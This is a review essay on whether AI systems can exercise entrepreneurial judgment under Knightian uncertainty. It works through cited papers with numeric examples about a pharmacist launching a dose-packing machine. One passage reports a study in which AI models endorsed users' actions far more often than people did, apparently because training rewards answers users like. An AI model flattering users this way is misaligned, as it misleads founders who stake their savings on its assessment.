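| Hardest | Deciding under Knightian uncertainty, planning over years, finding ideas that contradict several accepted beliefs | Deciding whether to order 500 machines |

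Apple's first iPhone, launched in 2007, is the article's business example of the hardest kind. Most people in the industry thought that a phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a stripped-down operating system, a plastic screen and, if expensive, a fast 3G connection. Apple rejected all five beliefs. On this account, an LLM trained only on text written by 2006 would have proposed a slightly better BlackBerry. A user could tell the model to reject conventional wisdom, but would first have to know which parts to reject.

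This reply answers the suggestion of clever prompting, but a human founder doesn't know which beliefs to reject either. Apple's engineers built one early prototype with a keyboard in case typing on glass failed, so they were partly learning as they went. Leaving out 3G was a compromise because the chips used too much power, and Apple added it the following year. Managers at BlackBerry, Nokia and Microsoft had decades of experience and still misjudged the phone. If failing to foresee the iPhone shows that a system can't judge, it shows the same about nearly everyone in the industry. The 2006 model is also only a thought experiment. Developers could test the idea by training a model on text from before 2007, asking it for a thousand phone designs, and checking whether any resemble the iPhone.

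### Claims about training that have dated

*Mean Articulation Machines* relies mostly on tests of models from 2020 to 2025. In one test of finding the most likely explanation for everyday observations, people score about 96 per cent, while models scored about 45 per cent in 2020 and about 72 per cent in 2025. The article treats these scores as a sign that the models' design holds them back. But models of the same basic design closed more than half the gap in five years, so the scores are poor evidence of a fixed limit.

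Another test used simple ciphers. Models from 2023 could decode text in which every letter was shifted thirteen places along the alphabet, a cipher common on the internet, but failed when the shift was two or eight places. Anyone who understood the rule would find all three equally easy, so the test exposed a real weakness. An agent can now overcome this weakness by writing a short program that shifts letters by any number of places. The article also reports that plans went wrong after five or ten steps, but agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

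Felin and Holweg's explanation is also out of date, because it describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In later stages, developers reward the model for solving problems correctly, even when few people have written down the solution, so its answers no longer depend only on how often something appears in the training text. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before. Felin and Holweg wrote in a footnote that they were describing the AI of their time, and that later systems might replicate the reasoning they thought unique to people.

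Agents also weaken the claim that AI has only old data to work with. An agent running the pharmacist's ten trial machines could offer them at two different rents, read the usage logs each night and change the offer. It would then be producing new data by intervening, which Felin and Holweg say AI cannot do. Any system that can act and observe the results can use the Wrights' method of guessing, testing, measuring and guessing again.

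It works best where results come quickly and cheaply. *The Future You Can't Retrieve*, by the blogger idosum, cites company figures in which Anthropic's models improved from a threefold to a 52-fold speedup on an optimisation task within a year. Speed is easy to measure after every change, but the pharmacist might wait a year to learn whether homes renew their contracts, and she can place her first big order only once. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) expect AI to enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

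Nobody has good measurements for the hardest row of the table. *Mean Articulation Machines* acknowledges that no benchmark tests judgment under radical uncertainty or the ability to find a truly new strategy. It therefore infers from the design of LLMs that they cannot do these things, but the same sort of inference underestimated LLMs on easier tasks. Researchers can at least score forecasts about new ventures, as one tournament did with Kickstarter campaigns.

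### Four sources of uncertainty

Other critics base their arguments on the nature of the future rather than the design of LLMs. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, argue that AI's usefulness to entrepreneurs depends on how well it handles four linked problems they call actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. They look in each problem for "computational irreducibility". A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can learn its outcome faster than by working through every step.

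More data would help most with ignorance. The pharmacist doesn't know how many homes are tied to long contracts with their present suppliers, but the homes have this information, and an AI agent could ask them all in an afternoon. In *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, Weiser and von Krogh expect AI to help decision-makers by scanning their surroundings in this way and by modelling scenarios. Some facts, such as a rival's private plans, would stay hidden however much computing power was used.

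Even with all the facts about the present, she might be unable to work out what would follow from them, which is roughly the problem of practical indeterminism. Suppose a machine jams during its first week in one home. The manager there may mention it to the managers of three others, or may forget. A computer can simulate thousands of such chains of events and show which results are common, so more computing power would help, except where tiny initial differences lead to very different results or where a faithful simulation would take as long as the events themselves.

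Agentic novelty arises because people think of things to do that nobody had done before. For example, inspectors might start to treat the machine's log as a legal record, and no data from before the launch could show them doing it. A computer could list many possible uses for a log, perhaps including this one, but someone would still have to notice which one mattered. More AI could make this problem worse, because if AI agents also devise new products and tactics, each firm will face more surprises.

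### A forecast that every firm acts on

Competitive recursion occurs when firms react to one another's predictions. Suppose a region has 500 dose-packing machines in use, each renting for $90 a month, and every extra machine lowers that rent by two cents. Ten other firms could supply machines at a cost of $60 a month per machine, and all ten subscribe to the same AI forecasting service. Each year, each firm sets its supply afresh at ten machines for every dollar of forecast rent above $60.

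The service forecasts $90, the current rent, so each firm supplies 300 machines, and the 3,000 extra machines push the rent down to $30. The forecast would have been right if nobody had acted on it. The next year the service forecasts $30, so no firm supplies any machines, and the rent goes back to $90. A service that projects the latest rent forward will be wrong every year.

A better service would allow for the firms' reactions. If it forecasts a rent of *f* dollars, the firms will supply 100 × (*f* − 60) machines between them, and the rent will be

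90 − 0.02 × 100 × (*f* − 60) = 210 − 2*f*

The forecast comes true if *f* = 210 − 2*f*, which gives *f* = 70. The firms then supply 1,000 machines and the rent is $70, as forecast.

So firms can all act on a forecast without making it false, provided the forecaster knows how they will react. That knowledge can easily become wrong, because one of the ten firms may hold back or bring out a better machine once it realises that the other nine follow the forecast. The service and the firm can each try to anticipate the other, and more computing power doesn't obviously end this contest if both have it.

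*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* examines a milder version mathematically. In its model, every firm in a market lets an AI agent choose its business model from a catalogue that may contain trillions of entries. The agent forecasts the results over a fixed period, chooses, and learns only from what happens to its own firm. The article proves that such a market settles into a state in which each agent's forecasts are almost perfect for the path the market actually follows, and each choice is the best one given those forecasts. This holds even if the market sometimes produces kinds of results the agents had no category for.

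Competition therefore doesn't necessarily ruin the forecasts, but the firms may still miss better opportunities. An agent that wrongly rates a business model as poor never tries it, so it never discovers the mistake. The firms in the example might keep renting out machines at $70 for years when selling them would have earned more.

In the model, a human manager can restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalogue. The article assumes, but does not prove, that people can think of something outside the catalogue. It also shows that managers have little reason to intervene while profits are high. The agents get stuck because they learn only from their own choices, and the article cites earlier research in which managers of ordinary firms neglected worthwhile improvements for a similar reason.

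### Limits that people share

Several claims about the future apply to people as much as to AI. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) argues that nobody inside an economy that keeps producing new things can list all its possible states. Anyone inside it has to replace their theories when something new doesn't fit the old concepts. The pharmacist and any agent she employs are both inside the economy. Bhidé doubts that AI will tame even the "banal uncertainties" that frustrate people, which puts AI and people in the same position.

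*Economics for a creative world* argues that the economy changes in ways that nobody can state in advance and no algorithm can capture, but that entrepreneurs still work out what is relevant. If the economy does change this way, nobody can reliably predict those changes, including entrepreneurs. The claim that entrepreneurs can still work out what is relevant needs separate evidence. Some do succeed in new markets, but if thousands try, some will succeed by luck. To show that people have a method machines lack, a study would have to find founders who repeatedly judge well in unfamiliar markets, and show that AI agents with the same information and budget do not.

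Felin and Holweg propose theory and experiment as that method. Their example of flight shows well how people discover things about nature, but it is less useful as a guide to markets, where conditions can change after an experiment. Air behaves the same way after somebody builds an aeroplane, but care homes that liked the machine in June may face new rules by December, and rivals will react to the launch itself. Townsend and colleagues make a similar point in their study of Knight's writings. They think scientific testing is of limited help to entrepreneurs because the future can diverge from the past in which they ran their tests.

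Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, a commentary on *Are the Futures Computable?*, question the concept of uncertainty itself. Knight's test gives some reason to do so, because whether someone can group a case with similar ones depends on their records and how well they can compare them. A system that had read the accounts of every small medical-device firm might find forty launches that resembled the pharmacist's in the ways that mattered, and estimate her chances from those. Her launch would then be a risk for the system but still uncertain for her. If inspectors had never treated a machine's log as a legal record, their decision to do so would still surprise them both.

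## The view that entrepreneurial judgment is search and evaluation, which machines can do

If people and machines face the same limits, then perhaps people who judge well are simply better at finding options and estimating what each is worth, both of which computers can do. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026), a working paper from Southern Methodist University's business school, takes roughly this position. It argues that people who deny that AI can exercise entrepreneurial judgment should define judgment in a way that would let a test prove them wrong, and that events are already proving them wrong under any such definition.

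### The entrepreneur of the gaps

The title plays on "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. Each time science explains something, such as lightning, God is left with less to do. An entrepreneur of the gaps would likewise be whoever does the parts of business that machines can't do yet. Suppose a sceptic says that judgment means telling good business plans from bad ones. If software learns to do that and he then says that judgment means thinking of the plan, he is describing the current limits of software rather than a human faculty.

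This has happened before with chess. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, recall that people thought the game required uniquely human intuition until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some sceptics who then changed their minds about chess had a good reason. A program that plays chess well can do very little else, so Deep Blue's win partly showed that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. Narrowing a claim after a machine passes a test can be honest, and settling the definition and the test before anyone sees the result helps keep it so.

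Rapp and Olbrich concede that entrepreneurial judgment has remained "virtually a black box", because the literature has described what judgment brings about but seldom what it consists of. *Entrepreneurial Judgment as Empathic Accuracy* offers a definition that a test could use. It ties good judgment to inferring other people's preferences well enough to anticipate how they will respond to a new offer. Before the trial loans, the pharmacist and an AI agent could each predict which of forty care homes will keep the machine and why. Whichever predicted better would have the better judgment in that sense.

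Foss and Klein's rule that only owners exercise original judgment fails the paper's demand for a testable standard, since no performance by a machine could count against it. But the rule isn't a retreat in response to machines' progress, because they published it long before language models could write a business plan. The paper also goes too far in claiming success by any testable standard a reader prefers. A sceptic could set a testable standard that requires an agent starting with only money to found firms in unfamiliar markets and out-earn matched human founders for five years. An agent could make progress towards that standard without meeting it.

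### When to stop looking

The paper draws on a model of shopping for its account of what judgment might consist of. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, asked how many sellers a buyer should approach when sellers charge different prices for the same thing. Quotes from 27 Chicago dealers for an identical Chevrolet in February 1959 ranged from $2,350 to $2,515, so it was worth asking around. But asking takes time, and each further quote tends to help less than the one before. If half of all sellers charge $2 and half charge $3, a buyer who asks one seller can expect to pay $2.50 on average, compared with $2.25 after asking two and $2.125 after asking three.

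Stigler's rule is to keep getting price quotes until the expected saving from one more is less than the cost of getting it. A buyer who wants 100 units and spends $10 worth of time on each quote should get three, because the third saves her $12.50 on average and a fourth would save only $6.25. If each quote costs her $1, she should get six. Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many quotes to get, as Lippman notes in *Search and the development of the economics of information* (2016). Later versions let her decide after each quote whether to get another, which suits a search for business ideas better.

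Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of every 1,000 ideas in some field 900 are worth nothing, 90 are worth $10,000, nine are worth $100,000 and one is worth $1,000,000. A searcher examines ideas at random, pays the same amount for each look, and can pursue only one idea. Before she has found anything, one more look brings an average gain of

0.09 × $10,000 + 0.009 × $100,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $2,800.

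Once she has a $10,000 idea, another look helps only if it turns up a better one, so the average gain from looking again falls to $1,800. With a $100,000 idea, the average gain is $900. She stops looking when the average gain is less than the cost of another look.

| Cost of one look | She stops at the first idea worth at least | Average number of looks | Average spent on looking | Average value of the idea she finds |
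|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $10,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 100 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| $20 | $1,000,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |

If a human analyst costs $2,000 per idea, she should take the first one that is worth anything, and nine times in ten it will be worth only $10,000. An AI agent that can examine an idea for $20 should continue until it finds one worth a million dollars, and on average it will spend no more than the analyst did. The analyst was right to stop early, because at $2,000 per idea the million-dollar one wasn't worth looking for. On this view, much of what people call vision may be the ability to examine ideas cheaply.

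The example assumes that each look reveals what an idea is really worth. Suppose instead that the agent mistakes one worthless idea in a hundred for a million-dollar one, and so raises nine false alarms, on average, for each real find. *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, an article on the *Journal of Management Studies* website, similarly says that generative AI has made new business ideas plentiful, so the hard part is now telling which are real opportunities. If a $5,000 pilot can expose a false alarm, testing all ten ideas costs $50,000 and the search is still very profitable. If the only test is a $400,000 launch, the search loses money. Cheap search therefore helps much less with decisions like the pharmacist's order, where a pilot leaves important questions open.

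The searcher also has to know how many ideas of each value there are, or she can't calculate the gain from another look. Stigler admitted that a buyer in a wholly new market doesn't know how widely prices vary, and so doesn't know how much to search. She would have to estimate the variation as she searched, a problem he left to others. Being able to examine many more ideas helps here too. After 200 looks without a million-dollar idea, the analyst has learned little, because that would happen about 82 per cent of the time even if one idea in a thousand were that good. If an agent examines 5,000 and finds none, it has strong reason to think such ideas are rarer than that. By Knight's own test, it has turned some uncertainty into risk. But this works only if the ideas are similar enough to count together and their value doesn't change during the search.

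The working paper also points to a resemblance between LLMs and constrained maximisation, the textbook problem of getting as much of something as possible within a limit. Training makes an LLM's prediction errors as small as its size and the available computing power allow. Stigler's buyer similarly gets the best price she can, given the value of her time. This resemblance is weak evidence, because a model produced by optimisation doesn't necessarily optimise anything when it chooses a business.

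### Relaxing the limits on human thought

Over lunch in 1943, the computing pioneer Alan Turing told Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that he wanted to build a "mediocre brain" like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, rather than a powerful one. It would take in facts about prices and answer whether to buy or sell. Felipe Csaszar, a strategy professor at the University of Michigan, retells the story with his co-authors and thinks this ambition is now within reach.

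Csaszar's argument starts from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for the fact that people have too little knowledge, attention and computing power to find the best option, so they settle for one that seems good enough. Csaszar told Olenick (2026), in *At Michigan Ross, Training Students To Leverage Increased Cognition*, that business strategy exists because of these limits. Managers use simple frameworks because the real problem is too complex for anyone to hold in mind. AI relaxes these limits, an effect Csaszar calls "unbounding rationality".

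His essay in the *Can AI Do Strategy?* debate applies this to three mental operations. The first is representation, or how a person describes a problem to herself. The pharmacist might keep half a dozen facts about a care home in mind, whereas a computer could use hundreds of facts about every home in the country. In *What Leaders Need to Know About Strategy in the Age of AI*, an interview with his business school, Csaszar points out that banks already decide on loans with models too complicated for a person to follow. The second operation is search, where AI can examine millions of combinations of products and markets. The third is aggregation, which means combining different people's opinions. One AI agent could propose a plan while others play the critic, the rival and the customer, and none would defer to the boss.

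Csaszar and colleagues add that people are inconsistent. An investor who would score the same plan seven on Monday and four on Friday makes costly mistakes even if her scores are right on average. An LLM with fixed settings gives much steadier answers. Consistency may be the most convincing of the claimed advantages because it doesn't require the machine to understand business better than people do. They acknowledge that a model tends to repeat its own errors, whereas different people make different ones. In their trial, several LLMs ranked live Kickstarter campaigns more accurately than managers and investors did. Csaszar and colleagues take this as evidence that AI is good at evaluation, but say it does not refute the objection from Knightian uncertainty.

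Csaszar has in mind a large system, with LLMs as parts, that generates and tests options on a huge scale, rather than a chief executive asking a chatbot what to do next. Chess and Go programs work this way. Their method of scoring positions is fairly rough, but it becomes powerful because they apply it to so many. However, a chess program can play out a sequence of moves because the rules fix what each move does, and no rules fix what care-home inspectors will do. To deal with this, Csaszar proposes adding simulations and real experiments, and making strategy "verifiable" by scoring systems on results, so that they have something to learn from. One of his proposed tests is forecasting how share prices react to a company's announcements. That is easy to score, but a system that learned from it would learn investors' opinions of a strategy, which can be wrong.

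Csaszar also answers the objection that if every firm can rent the same AI, it may give none of them an edge. He replies that everyone could get on the internet in 1995, yet Amazon and Google gained lasting advantages by seeing its possibilities sooner than others. That seems right about early adopters, but Stigler's model suggests that the gains from search itself will shrink. Stigler expected prices to move closer together as buyers searched more, because fewer people would pay the high ones. Similarly, if ten firms can each run the search for $20, several of them will find the million-dollar idea, competition will reduce its value to each, and customers would gain more than the firms.

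Even so, Csaszar expects people to keep making the final decisions for the foreseeable future. His main reason is that somebody has to be accountable, not that a machine would choose badly.

### Betting odds for an untried launch

Evaluation seems to need probabilities, and Knight held that nobody can measure them in a case like the pharmacist's. Bayesians reply that her own decision reveals a subjective probability. Suppose the launch will bring in $1,000,000 if care homes want the machine and nothing if they don't, and she cares only about the average return. If she places the order at $400,000 but would refuse at $500,000, she puts the chance of success between 40 and 50 per cent. On this view, "Knightian uncertainty" is just a name for odds that people find hard to put into words. A machine with odds and payoffs can decide in the same way.

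Actual choices rarely reveal odds so precisely. If running her own company is worth $100,000 to her whatever happens, the same order shows only that she puts the chance above 30 per cent. The economist Vlad Tarko gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who refused to sell Facebook for sums that outsiders thought enormous. He may have been vain, or may have thought Facebook would change far more than the bidders expected. And the people who stood by their choices in Ellsberg's urn problem had no consistent odds to reveal. So the Bayesian claim is false as a description of how everyone acts. But one can always choose some odds and act on them, whether or not the odds are good, and this weaker claim is enough for a machine.

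Tarko's own position is subtler than a flat denial of uncertainty. José Luis Ricón, who sets it out in Nintil's *Jousting with the Knightian knights* (2015), explains that for Tarko every probability depends on background assumptions. Say the pharmacist thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that homes mainly want to cut waste, in which case the launch has a 70 per cent chance of success. Otherwise they mainly want to please inspectors, and the chance is 20 per cent. Her overall figure is

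0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

That figure assumes that homes have one of these two motives. She could assign a probability to that assumption as well, but she would need further assumptions, and those would rest on further assumptions in turn, without end. Tarko therefore keeps a version of Knight's distinction, in which risk is the probability given the assumptions and uncertainty is the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. He concludes that nobody can eliminate uncertainty completely.

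Bhidé, who ties uncertainty to the evidence people know they are missing, has a different objection to the Bayesian view. A founder who says "50 per cent" after talking to three care homes has less evidence than one who says it after talking to three hundred, although both would accept the same bet. Bhidé is right that a single number hides this difference. Bayesians can still represent it, because the first founder's estimate would move much further after the next few conversations, so she should be willing to pay more for them. A machine can work this out too, so Bhidé's objection is a good reason to want more than one number from a machine, but it doesn't show that machines can't provide more.

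### Odds that leave out what happens

A more serious problem is that coherent odds can still leave out the outcome that occurs, because coherence requires only that a person's bets do not contradict one another. The pharmacist's 50 per cent was coherent, but it left out the possibility that inspectors would adopt the machine's log as a legal record.

Tarko answers by adding an item called "something else" to the list. Because this leaves the relative odds of the listed outcomes unchanged, he concludes that a rational person will always make the same decision as before. But the decision can change. Without the extra item, the pharmacist's launch has an even chance of gaining $600,000 or losing $400,000, an average gain of $100,000. If "something else" has a 20 per cent chance, each listed outcome has a 40 per cent chance, and together they contribute an average gain of $80,000. If the unlisted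 events would cost her $500,000 on average, the launch now loses $20,000 on average, and she should stay out. The decision is certain to stay the same only if the unlisted events would affect her equally whether she launches or not.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that betting odds eliminate Knightian uncertainty. It is weaker against machines, because the pharmacist can't price an event she hasn't thought of any better than a machine can. But she can limit her losses. If she launches through a limited company and can lose no more than the $400,000, then even if every unlisted event costs her all of it, the launch breaks even on average. The 20 per cent is still a guess, but she didn't have to imagine any of the events. An AI agent could follow the same policy.

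People might still be quicker than AI agents to notice that their list of possible events was wrong. An agent with an excellent forecasting record could miss such an error, much as the agents modelled in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* miss the options they never try. Researchers could test this by running a business simulation, introducing an event that no player had listed, and measuring how soon founders and agents change their plans.

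### Noticing without looking

Kirzner objects to the idea of search itself. In *How Markets Work*, he argues that an opportunity may go unused even when finding it would be free, because everyone has overlooked it. That can't happen in Stigler's model, where a buyer who can look for free looks everywhere. *Discovery and the Deepself* draws the contrast in Stigler's own terms by saying that a person who has such an insight had not decided what to search for or where. The pharmacist's colleagues walked past the same bins as she did and could have looked for free, so lowering the cost of search would not have helped them.

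This criticism of Stigler's model is correct. The model doesn't explain why one person sees a problem in a bin of old medicine where another sees rubbish. The working paper's claim that judgment closely resembles Stigler's search therefore leaves out what Kirzner considered the essential part of entrepreneurship. He would also count the comparison with constrained maximisation against LLMs, if it holds. He complained that the textbook decision-maker, with fixed goals and known resources, only computes an answer that the data already contain.

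The criticism is harder to turn into a limit on what machines can do. Suppose an AI agent that pays a care home's bills adds to its monthly report that the home throws away a tenth of the medicine it buys. Nobody asked it to look for waste or business ideas. One could object that its training disposed it to mention anything odd, so it was searching in a very general way. But Kirzner held that people tend to notice what it is in their interest to notice. If a standing interest in profit doesn't turn a person's noticing into search, it is not clear why a disposition from training should do so for a machine. The machine has no interest of its own in the profit, which may matter for whether it should be called "alert", but it still reported the waste.

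A broad search can also find things people overlooked. An agent told to read every invoice in a thousand homes and report whatever looks inefficient would not count as alert, but it might still find the pharmacist's opportunity before she does. Kirzner's distinction would then be sound but make no difference to who gets the profit. The distinction matters more where nobody has recorded the problem, because the agent can't notice a full bin that appears in no document or photograph.

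Tarko explains alertness as a difference in assumptions. One person sees an opportunity that others miss because she starts from a different picture of the world and so gives it a higher probability. This account fits machines more easily than Kirzner's does, since a machine can also have unusual assumptions. But it also suggests a danger in many firms relying on the same model, because they are likely to share its blind spots. Founders who judge for themselves don't all overlook the same thing, so one may profit from another's mistake. Asking the model to play a critic or a rival may not help much, because its training is the same in every role.

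## The view that AI and entrepreneurs will divide the work

A person who checks a model's proposals can guard against blind spots that every copy of the model shares. Some economists and management scholars expect entrepreneurship to work this way, with machines making forecasts and producing ideas while people decide what the forecasts are worth and which ideas to drop. Three economists at the University of Toronto, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), give the most precise version of this view. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, they argue that the recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction, which they define as using known information to generate new information. They use "judgment" for the separate and "very specific skill" of working out what each action would be worth in each situation that might arise.

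### What a forecast is worth

Suppose the pharmacist's launch would earn $200,000 in a good market and lose $100,000 in a bad one. The two are equally likely, and staying out earns nothing. If she launches without a forecast, she makes on average

0.5 × $200,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000.

With a perfect forecast, she launches only if the market is good, which brings her average to 0.5 × $200,000, or $100,000. The forecast is therefore worth $50,000 to her.

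But a forecaster predicts facts, such as whether care homes will be short of staff next year, and somebody still has to know whether a shortage makes the market good or bad. Short-staffed homes might rent the machine to save labour, or they might have nobody free to load it. If the pharmacist has no idea which is more likely, news of a shortage leaves her with the same even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000, so she launches whatever the forecast is and averages $50,000 as before.

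| | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know how a shortage affects rentals | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| She knows | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In this example, the forecast and the knowledge of payoffs are worth $50,000 together but nothing separately, which is why cheap forecasts can make judgment more valuable. The pharmacist had no reason to pay for advice on how a shortage would affect rentals while nobody could predict staffing, but once the forecast is free, she should pay up to $50,000 for that advice.

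The full model adds that working out payoffs takes time. If it takes too long, the decision-maker doesn't do it, and the forecast is useless. If it is slow but worthwhile, a forecast saves her from thinking about situations that won't arise, so prediction and judgment are complements. If she judges very quickly, she can work through every situation beforehand, which makes the two substitutes.

Real forecasts are also imperfect, so she needs to know how much she could gain or lose as well as which market is the good one. If the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, a launch after a favourable one gains $140,000 on average, and a launch after an unfavourable one loses $40,000. She launches only on favourable forecasts, which come half the time, so she averages $70,000, which is $20,000 more than she would make without the forecast. A forecast that is right only 60 per cent of the time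 is worth nothing, because she would launch even after an unfavourable one, which would still gain her $20,000 on average. And if a bad market would cost her $1,000,000, she should stay out even after a favourable forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point about a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A bank that is certain whether the payment is honest or fraudulent knows what to do, but an unsure one has to know how much it would lose from each kind of mistake.

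### A narrower sense of judgment

Knight used "judgment" much more broadly, to cover both a manufacturer's estimate of his prospects and his confidence in that estimate. In the Toronto model both are predictions, which a machine may supply. Having machines predict while people judge therefore gives machines a large part of what Knight thought earned entrepreneurs their profit. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, later called the narrower skill "payoff judgment", a name that distinguishes it from Knight's broader sense.

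Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 model also doesn't really account for Knightian uncertainty. In complex settings, they separate the situations a machine can predict from those it can't tell apart. They assume that thinking about payoffs isn't worthwhile in the second group, so the safe choice is best. The pharmacist's order probably belongs in that group. On this assumption she should keep her money, and a one-line program could make that choice. They accept the general implication that the most complex tasks may be easier to automate than simpler ones, since a machine can follow a default as well as a person can.

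They expect people to deal mainly with events that are uncommon but still predictable. In a rental firm, software can handle common events such as late payment, because somebody already knows the best response. For events too odd to predict, it can apply a default, perhaps suspending the rent. People would handle cases such as a household asking to share its machine with a neighbour. This is a plausible picture of management, but founding a business nobody has tried is quite different.

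### When machines learn the payoffs too

Agrawal and colleagues assume the division of labour in their model rather than deriving it. They write in a footnote that "we assume that only humans can do judgment". Their reason in 2019 was that AI could not work out what people want, except in simple experiments in closed settings. They also held that learning payoffs is not a prediction problem.

That is doubtful when the payoffs are money. If the pharmacist cares only about profit, then what short-staffed homes would pay is a fact about the world. An AI agent could estimate it from the records of other equipment firms, or test it by lending machines to a few such homes. In *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), the decision-maker can learn a payoff only by experiencing the situation. An agent that ran rental firms for a thousand owners would experience far more situations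 than any one owner. Once it knew how a shortage affects rentals, it could combine that with the forecast and earn the full $100,000 average for the pharmacist. She would still receive the money as the firm's owner, but nobody would pay her for knowing about shortages.

Payoffs also depend on what the decider wants. A loss of $100,000 is worse for someone who has borrowed against her house than for an investor with fifty ventures, and the pharmacist might accept a lower profit if the machine saved more medicine. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal argues that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. An AI system can learn much about these too, by asking the pharmacist how much she could bear to lose or by watching what she chooses, but she remains the authority on whether its picture of her preferences is right. This gives people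 a lasting role, though a smaller one than the word "judgment" suggests, because knowing what one wants, while sometimes hard, is not a business skill.

### Rejecting ideas that only look good

In *Opportunity Search in the Era of GenAI*, Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin divide the work at a different point, with machines producing ideas and people rejecting the bad ones. They worry that many of the plentiful ideas from generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) are false opportunities. In their example, an entrepreneur asks an AI system for a gap in the market for health supplements. The market data, consumer trends and competitors' positions all seem to fit together. She spends her savings and a year on the product, then finds that the gap never existed. She has also lost the chance to do something more realistic with that year.

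A calculation with invented numbers shows why rejecting bad ideas becomes the scarce skill. A founder thinks of 20 ideas, of which two are real opportunities. She accepts 90 per cent of real opportunities and 10 per cent of false ones, so about half of the ideas she accepts are real. An AI system then gives her 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are real. If she accepts the same percentages, she ends up with 18 real ideas and 98 false ones, so only about one in six is real. To get back to half without losing any more real ideas, she would have to accept less than 2 per cent of the false ones. The argument depends on the AI system's ideas being worse on average than hers, because if they were real as often as her own, about half of those she accepted would still be real.

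Ramoglou and colleagues propose a model with three stages, which they call Expansion, Contraction and Realism. In the first, the entrepreneur uses AI to widen the set of ideas in a targeted way, so that it probably contains some real opportunities. In the second, she systematically eliminates the false ones instead of looking for evidence to support her favourite. Nobody can be certain that an idea will work until it has, but she can sometimes find a decisive reason why it won't, such as a cost that no customer would cover. They recommend rules of thumb for this stage, drawing on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's work on how simple rules can serve people well under uncertainty if they suit the setting. The pharmacist might drop any idea that requires homes to break a supply contract before they can try it.

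They put people in charge of the elimination because, as they write in their summary for the Journal of Management Studies, AI excels at creative ideas while human intelligence gives entrepreneurs "a more realistic sense of possibility". The entrepreneur's role would then be to restrain machine creativity rather than to be unusually creative, and governments might do better to fund training in judgment than in creativity.

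The evidence is mixed on whether people do have the more realistic sense. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 articles, describes a test by Cheng and colleagues in which eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One likely cause is that developers train models to give answers users like. A model with this habit is a poor judge of its user's ideas, but users may also be poor at checking its advice. D'Angelo and colleagues found that founders' existing beliefs shaped how they used AI, and that its answers then strengthened those beliefs. In Krupp and colleagues' study of problem-solving, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers an AI system gave them. In the Kickstarter tournament, teams that combined people and models did not beat the best model alone.

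A better reason to keep people involved in at least some of the elimination is that they have information the model lacks. The pharmacist may know that the night nurses in her homes refuse to use touchscreens. She could type this in, and a model could then allow for it, but only if she or the model had identified it as relevant.

### Competence in language

Ramoglou and Chandra also worked on a paper that is more optimistic about machines, *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work* (Ramoglou, Shang and colleagues, 2026). They and their coauthors reject the view that LLMs can't help with tasks requiring judgment because they don't think. They take the idea that reasoning and understanding are abilities people exercise in language from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the idea that claims about intelligence should rest on testable performance from Turing. If both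 ideas are right, a system that has mastered only language may still be competent enough to help entrepreneurs substantially.

Two studies tested LLMs on the stories founders tell to win support. In the first, an LLM used persuasive strategies known from entrepreneurship research without being explicitly told to, and experts rated its stories as clearer and more persuasive. In the second, the LLM revised stories to address the concerns of different stakeholders, who then became more willing to back the venture.

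These results seriously challenge the view that only people can tell what worries a lender or a customer, but they don't show that an LLM knows whether the venture is sound. The same LLM could write an excellent pitch for the health supplement, which would make it harder for a lender to turn the idea down. So the two papers are compatible, and progress in the skill that one documents could worsen the problem that the other describes. The 2026 paper also calls for fine-grained Turing tests comparing people and machines on particular entrepreneurial tasks. Rejecting bad ideas could be one of those tasks, and if a machine did it better than people, that would refute the claim about realism.

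### AI advice for small firms in Kenya

A trial in Kenya divided the work in a similar way: an AI adviser gave advice, and business owners decided what to do with it. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs who sold food and drink, farmed, washed cars or ran other small businesses. From May to November 2023, half of them, chosen by lottery, could put questions over WhatsApp to a business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Four in five had never used a generative AI tool before. The researchers describe the design in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

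The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenues or profits, but the effect differed between owners. Those whose businesses had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. The two effects differed by over 0.20 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the firms' results vary. The two groups acted on different advice, though they did not seem to differ in what they asked or in what the adviser told them.

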